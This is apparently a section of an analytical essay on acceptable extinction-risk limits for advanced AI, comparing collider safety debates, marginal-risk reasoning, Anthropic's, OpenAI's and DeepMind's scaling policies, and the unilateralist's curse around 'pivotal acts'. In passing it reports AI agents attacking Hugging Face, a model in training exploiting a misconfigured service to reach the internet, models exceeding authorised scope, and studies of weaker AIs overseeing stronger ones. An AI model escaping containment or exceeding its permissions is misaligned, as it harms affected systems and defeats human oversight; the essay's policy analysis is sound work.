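Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist, but two groups also looked for evidence that didn't rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, so if these produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have survived for 4.5 billion years and astronomers would see many more stars explode. One group used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the chance of disaster during RHIC's ten-year life of between one in 100,000 and one in 50 billion, depending on how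 cautious its assumptions were. The other used supernovae and got a main bound of one in 50 million.

Kent objected to how the groups interpreted these numbers. The supernova group wrote that its bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But the bound allowed a risk of one in 50 million over the ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million times as long, so the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The Moon group first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew this after Kent objected, and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then the American government had given permission, as Kent understood it, partly because of the original version.

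Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population of about six billion. The supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Moon bound allows up to 60,000. Kent thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". It seems to me a fair way to judge whether a bound is reassuring on its own, although Kent noted that these are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero.

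He compared the risk with a British rule on radioactive waste, which allows roughly a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaled up to killing the whole population, the same standard allows a risk of about one in 10¹⁵ per year. He put the limit at one in 10²² if future generations count equally.

When CERN reviewed the safety of its larger collider in 2008, it again relied mainly on evidence from nature, arguing that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes on Earth. AI developers have no comparable evidence that superintelligence is safe, because no natural process has been producing it. They also have no equivalent of the nitrogen calculation.

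### Numbers that people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has suggested about one in 100 million per year as a starting point for the highest acceptable extinction risk. In a population of eight billion, that is 80 expected deaths a year, which Kent would find far too many. Kent gives about the same yearly chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth. Russell argues that companies are far from meeting even this limit. A company whose system has a 10% chance of causing extinction within a year would have to make it ten million times safer to meet the limit.

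In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. They studied games, including debates, in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. The overseer succeeded in roughly half of the debates and in fewer than one in seven of the other games when the gap in strength was equivalent to that between two chess players, the better of whom would score about 91% of the points. Such experiments can show that a method of control is bad, but they can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

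Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which triggers precautions once a model can do something dangerous. Risk thresholds are defined by the outcomes people care about, but nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. The researchers therefore recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. They don't propose a number for the risk threshold.

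They also discuss whether to limit the total risk or only the marginal risk, which is what a system adds to the risk that would exist anyway. For something that already happens, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer to limit the marginal risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to new risks, and their example of one is AI escaping human control. They warn that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

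The most important official text so far also avoids numbers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies in some other way. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to:

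- define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
- explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable;
- add a safety margin for tests that miss something, safeguards that fail and later improvements in the model;
- develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and otherwise restrict or withdraw it, add safeguards and assess it again.

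Before putting a model on the market, the developer also has to send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The developer may express the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

Each company therefore chooses its own limit, and two companies could call very different risks acceptable. But the code requires a company to explain its limit to someone outside, which nobody asked of Compton. A signatory that judged its own system's risk unacceptable also could not go ahead on the ground that a rival would do worse, because the code's rules on accepting risk contain no such exception. The timing of the assessment leaves a gap, though, because the code requires a full one at least before a model goes on the market, and someone planning a pivotal act might never sell the system.

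### When holding back is also dangerous

The strongest objection to absolute limits is that they can forbid an act that would save many lives. In the earlier example, the background risk is 20%, and an act that does no harm itself leaves a risk of 8%. If deploying the developer's system has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk of deploying it is about 8.1%. Deploying it would then save about 950 million lives in expectation compared with holding back. Russell's limit, taken as an allowance for one year, would still forbid deployment, because 0.1% is 100,000 times the limit.

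Regulators don't normally face this choice. If they refuse permission for a chemical plant, people pay more for chemicals. When the alternative does kill people, regulators sometimes take that into account. The NRC, for example, compared nuclear power with coal when it set its reactor goals. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold. Regulatory practice therefore supports setting the limit beforehand, taking the benefits into account, and leaving the decision to somebody other than the applicant. It doesn't support a rule that completely ignores the danger of inaction.

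Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an argument that sounds similar, the "asteroid test", which holds that an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent rejects it, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everybody alive will die within about 120 years anyway, so the killings hardly change the total. He is right, but his objection doesn't refute the case for a pivotal act, because a pivotal act is supposed to remove the larger danger, while running a collider does nothing about asteroids. His objection does refute a developer who argues only that its system is safer than a rival's, if deploying it would not stop the rival.

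Defenders of absolute limits distrust the estimates used in the break-even formula more than the formula itself. A developer can justify a more dangerous system by raising its estimate of the background risk, and few outsiders can check that estimate. An absolute limit removes this option. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable, which a limit set in advance prevents. But they note that such a limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk from their own systems. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies break a risk into steps and have a different person estimate each one, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

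Critics reply that nobody can measure AI risks precisely enough to apply such limits. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a failure rate is below one in 100 million, a developer needs about 300 million independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble a deployment that has never happened, and the system may recognise that it is being tested. No AI developer can run such tests, so for now a limit like Russell's amounts to a ban. Russell would presumably accept that, since he thinks the burden of proof is on the companies.

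A developer needs a very precise argument to show that it meets a limit of one in 100 million, but a rough one is enough to know that it doesn't. An estimate that the deployment risk is between 1% and 30% is very vague, yet the whole range is above even the one-in-250 limit. The physicists established the safety of the Trinity test with an argument about mechanism, not by measuring a tiny frequency. They argued that the reaction would die out whatever the temperature, and others could check their reasoning. A comparable argument about an AGI would be more valuable than a low estimate of the risk.

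Koessler and colleagues also describe a weaker use of limits that answers part of both complaints. A company whose system exceeded the threshold would have to bring in outside testers or notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the deployment. Deployment would not be forbidden automatically, so the system with the 0.1% risk could still go ahead if someone other than its developer also believed that the background risk was 20%.

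## What AI companies' policies allow when a rival is less careful

The leading AI companies have written their own rules for dangerous systems. Unlike most regulators' limits, these rules give a company some room to accept more risk when its rivals take fewer precautions. A developer that wants to deploy a risky system because of a rival can therefore cite such a policy for some support, but usually not enough to justify the deployment.

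### How small additions become a large risk

An absolute limit requires a developer to show that its system is safe enough, whereas a marginal-risk rule requires only that the system add little to the existing danger. The marginal-risk rule is reasonable if criminals can already plan cyberattacks with a rival's model, because strict safeguards on a second model with the same abilities would protect few people.

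The rule becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose that three companies each release a model every three months, and that the rule allows any model that adds no more than a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. If each model adds the full 2% and the chances are independent, every release is allowed, but the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹², or 22%, after a year and 38% after two years. An absolute limit of 5% on the total would have blocked the third release.

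The rule can also leave an entire risk uncounted. Suppose two companies have models that could help terrorists make the same weapon, and there is a 10% chance that terrorists will use it if they can get either model. Each company expects the other to release its model, so each concludes that its own adds no risk. Each is right if the other does release, but together they create a 10% risk for which neither takes responsibility.

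Misuse risks overlap like this because a terrorist needs only one model. The risk that a developer loses control of its own system mostly doesn't overlap with the risks from other systems. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a second system has an independent 10% chance, the total is 19%. The second system adds nine percentage points, almost as much as the ten it would add without the rival. So a developer planning a pivotal act gains very little by pointing out that others are reckless. It has to show that its act would reduce the risk from them, which is the break-even test again.

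### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", as restated in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The promise worked through if-then rules. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place.

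The 2023 text of Anthropic's promise made an exception for an extreme emergency. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in consultation with governments. That comes close to allowing a pivotal act, though not one that a company decides on alone. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add only a little to the overall risk. It would then acknowledge how high that risk was and press the American government to regulate.

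Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned this exception into the general approach. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one of them paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the precautions it will take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but can't commit to following on its own.

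Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced the change:

- **It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before they ended.
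- **Governments had not responded as it hoped.** It had expected that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade them, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company may be unable to build the later safeguards.** The research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

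Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. That is a fair defence, since the public learns more from an honest conditional promise than from an absolute one the company expects to break. But the third reason explains only why a company can't make some systems safe enough alone, not why it should then build them.

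Anthropic has revised the text four times since. The April 2026 changes made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, more power over outside reviews (Anthropic, 2026). In early November, the company was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

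### When Anthropic has committed to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, current as of 8 July 2026) has an appendix on competitors. Its two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company reaches that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

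| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall precautions | Yes, until it does |
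| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

One careless competitor close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. People argue for a pivotal act in exactly this situation. The first promise also lapses as soon as Anthropic believes it has lost its lead, even if its own system has become no safer.

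The promises also don't bind Anthropic when the evidence is unclear. It may go ahead if it thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody else is close, because that isn't clear evidence of a lead. It may also go ahead if it thinks there is a 60% chance that all its competitors are careful, because that isn't strong evidence that they are. Under an absolute limit, by contrast, a company that can't show its system is safe has to wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies.

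The policy doesn't require Anthropic to go ahead, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its own decision partly on marginal grounds, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

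These checks are useful because the company has to make its argument in writing to people who can refuse. But none of them sets a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The definition of marginal risk also makes a large assumption in referring to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Two companies that each treat the other's systems as unavoidable can both deploy systems that neither would have deployed alone.

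A developer might carry out a pivotal act with a model it never sells. Anthropic's policy covers models that only its staff use, but the company has up to 30 days to publish its analysis after it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The act could be over before anyone outside the company read that analysis. The recommendations for the industry go further and include controls meant to stop even a company's chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe. These controls would make it much harder for a few insiders to attempt a pivotal act in secret, but Anthropic has not promised to adopt them if other companies do not.

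### The threshold is no longer hypothetical

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

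After studying Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. In August, the company had estimated that the acceleration was below that, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the same unredacted report. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a company's promises shouldn't depend on the difference.

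Even now, the appendix probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it would be at least as hard to get strong evidence that all of them, including any in China, are careful. The clearer consequence is that outsiders will see more. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need, Anthropic has to give the full report to an independent reviewer, who publishes an assessment. The reviewer has 30 days to comment and can't veto anything.

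### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic's case assumes that the company is more careful than the developers that would take its place, and that its presence doesn't speed them up so much that the benefit disappears. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is no more careful than the others makes a disaster less likely by leaving the race.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic's chief executive thinks the company's presence helps, through a mechanism he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this pressure is strongest when it comes from the leading company, but he also admits that being ahead accelerates the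 whole field, and he does not estimate which effect is larger.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Dario Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's evidence is mostly about recruits and customers, who reward practices that they can see and that rivals can copy fairly easily. It isn't clear that a rival would give up a year's lead under the same pressure.

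Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a more specific objection from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3.0 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also cited a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded by listing steps the company had taken, including supporting a California safety law, filtering aggressively against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by taking these steps.

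Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. But Calvin complains that nobody outside the company can count on it doing so next time, when the stakes may be higher and a rival closer. The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, since he concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, a company can fall behind without losing all its influence, and it would lose less by pausing than the policy's argument suggests.

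Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI warn that marginal reasoning can make every company reckless, a concern that also applies to Anthropic's policy. The policy addresses this with the second promise in its appendix, which applies if all of Anthropic's close competitors are careful. That promise could keep a group of careful companies careful, but it does nothing about the first careless one.

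Amodei's essay doesn't support a pivotal act. He denies that his strategy is to win a race against developers of dangerous systems. He also thinks that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The statement about stopping is stronger than anything in the appendix because it has no exception for rivals, but it is one sentence in an essay by the chief executive, and the company's policy doesn't contain it. He does share one premise with defenders of pivotal acts, since he rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

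### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far below extinction. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, which could make an existing route to such harm much easier. It also needs safeguards while developing a model with "Critical" capability, which could open a completely new route.

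The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

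This is narrower than Anthropic's approach, since OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a particular rival has acted. A developer that expects a rival to build a catastrophic AI next year couldn't use the clause to act now. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is weak. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a comparable model whose filters block 80%. OpenAI could then block only 85% and still be more protective than the rival, even though fifteen times as many dangerous requests would get through. The other condition would have to prevent this, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how many of the users making those requests would have gone to the rival anyway.

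OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. It announced this on 18 August 2026, after its GPT-6 Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The new framework may not keep the rival clause, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to it will need to check.

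Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the loosest wording. The February 2025 version says that some safeguards have much less social value if other developers don't adopt them, and that the company's own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind set no test for deciding that a rival had fallen short and did not promise to stay more careful than that rival.

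All three companies have signed the European Union's code of practice, which has no such exception, so a company could follow its own policy and still not comply with the code.

### Risk in words instead of numbers

Companies usually describe the remaining risk in words. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

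To use such phrases in a break-even calculation, a reader has to turn them into numbers. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which makes the chance of unmitigated harm 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another could just as reasonably choose 10% and 55% and get 4.5%, fifteen times as much. In the early 1950s, Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they all agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

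Stating a risk as a number would not improve the underlying evidence, and "0.3%" might mislead people more than "very unlikely". METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's August report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. A finding of low risk may be enough for an ordinary release, but it isn't enough for a pivotal act, because the developer is claiming that its own risk is smaller than the risk of the alternative. Nobody can check that claim until the developer gives at least a range for each risk.

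OpenAI's ratings are even further from a probability, because they describe what a model can do. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month, with stronger safeguards. In November it gave another Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers had used that model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. So the highest rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it did lead the company to control who could use the model's most dangerous abilities.

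### What the companies held back in 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, although they were competing closely and no law made them do it. OpenAI was the first to stop training because something had gone wrong. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments in August. (These are the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.)

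On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a badly configured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

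These decisions are evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never stop. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, which gave it commercial, legal and political reasons to stop, whatever it thought about catastrophe. Its decisions are weaker evidence about what a company would do if its system seemed to be working well and the only sign of danger was an estimate.

Anthropic's latest delay is closer to that case. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model first. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security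 work, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur), and has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Six weeks is a lot if Amodei is right about how close the companies are. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of American models' lead over Chinese ones, which he thinks is at most six to twelve months. Anthropic accepted this even though its policy's promises to delay probably didn't apply, so the policy is a poor guide to how much restraint the company will show.

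A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, argues that the restraint is smaller than it looks. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company kept selling its existing products, and it released new versions of its leading models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index was also adding the company that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

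The same post gives the best reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences. Securities law therefore gave investors a more reliable commitment than the public gets from the scaling policy, which is voluntary and can be changed by Anthropic whenever its board agrees.

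In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. The rule could help with the problem of secret internal use, since a dangerous system would do less in its first two weeks. But a developer that believed in a pivotal act would probably classify the act as safety work.

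Both companies slowed down within a few months of each other, when each had a rival that also had reasons to be cautious. Neither was being overtaken by a less careful rival with a system it thought might kill everyone. A developer that says its rivals will never slow down now has to explain why two of the leading ones did. But the delays lasted weeks and both companies were worried, so the delays are weak evidence of what either would do against a rival that wasn't.

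## Correcting for errors in the developer's own estimate

Company policies mostly leave the developer to estimate how dangerous its own system is, how dangerous its rivals are and how likely the act is to work. Even an honest developer can get these estimates wrong, and its errors tend to favour deploying. An outside judge can therefore partly correct for them without knowing the true figures.

### The unilateralist's curse

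Suppose five developers could each attempt the same pivotal act, and the act would do more harm than good. Each developer is careful and unselfish, studies the question independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the act worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) imagines twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody. In a real case, an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 for "a spot of hunting", as many other people could have done.

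In their model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one actor carries out a harmful act is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time. The average of the five estimates would probably be close to the truth, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the most favourable estimate, which tends to be further from the truth when there are more actors.

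N may be greater than 1 even when a developer's lead is so long that nobody else could carry out the act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the means only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never developed them. If twenty groups considered building such a system and only the most optimistic one did, the curse took effect before the final decision. The developer can also reconsider every few months, and each time is another chance to go ahead by mistake.

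### Correlated judgements

Real developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and use similar tests, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all five share a single judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same flawed test, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chances of error about a harmful act are then:

| Who wrongly approves the act | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
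|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that any developer wrongly goes ahead, but they also make agreement much less reassuring. Suppose each of five developers has a one in ten chance of approving a harmful act. The chance that all five approve it is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rely on the same test. A developer that cites other experts' agreement should therefore show that those experts relied on different evidence.

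### When one actor can block a good act

The opposite error is to reject an act that would do more good than harm. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of making this error. If any of them may act alone, the world loses the act's benefit only if all five are wrong. But if all five must consent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

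Blocking is the more serious problem for anything that needs everyone to take part, such as a halt to AI development that would fail if one country with enough chips refused. It is also more serious if a catastrophe is so close that a missed chance won't come again. In other cases, people can reconsider a blocked act later, but they can't undo a deployment that has killed everyone. A majority vote is a better remedy for the curse than requiring unanimity, because it would keep both kinds of error below 1% if the five judged independently.

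### Three remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may settle the disagreement, but informed people often still disagree, and a developer may believe that revealing its plan would be dangerous.

An actor can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else would go ahead, so it should estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values and the actors' errors each have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but each of two actors should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require one above 1.

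If four actors follow this rule, the chance that one of them carries out an act with a value of −1 falls from 50% to 9%. An act with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But if one of the four ignores the rule, the chance of the harmful act rises to 21%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly apply the curse to everyone who acts alone, even those who allow for it. That is a fair correction, but a developer that says it has allowed for the curse should be able to show how much it raised its standard.

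The last remedy is to let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest of the five company heads decide, would reduce the 41% to 10%, although Bostrom and colleagues prefer a majority vote or an existing institution. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules the following February. National law may not be enough for an act that affects the whole world, because the government most in favour of the act might permit it.

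*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But they argue that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance was useful. History is an even weaker guide to an act that could kill everybody, because a failure would have left nobody to look back on it.

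### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The curse concerns several actors with honest errors. A single developer with a careful calculation has another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

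Suppose that experts calculate a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the experts' argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times what the experts calculated. Making their calculation more precise would hardly change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the risk of a black-hole disaster at CERN's large collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that any human argument contains a mistake.

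One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument for the RHIC collider's safety, which they also examined, has about 30 steps and gives a calculated risk below one in 500 million per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance that the argument contains a flaw is 0.3%.

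The safety argument for RHIC wrongly treated humanity's survival so far as evidence of safety, since people can only find themselves in a world that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected the error. The corrected risk was still tiny, so the error did no harm, but the physicists who approved the collider had not known about it.

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers miscalculated even though they understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high.

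In the earlier example, the background risk is 20% and the break-even is 13%. Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, but the chance is 50% if its safety argument is flawed. The overall risk then exceeds the break-even once the chance of a flaw is above about 26%. That threshold would still be about 26% if the developer had calculated one in a billion instead of 0.1%. So a judge should spend less time on the calculated number and more on whether the argument is sound.

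The same correction lowers a very high background risk. A developer may estimate a 90% chance of extinction if it holds back. If there is a 30% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be only 10%, the corrected background risk is 66%. For the act described earlier, with an 80% chance of working, the break-even risk drops from 87% to 59%. A developer that defends a pivotal act usually claims a low risk for its own system and a high one for everybody else's. Allowing for error raises the first estimate and lowers the second, and both changes weaken its case. The correction could raise or lower a middling estimate.

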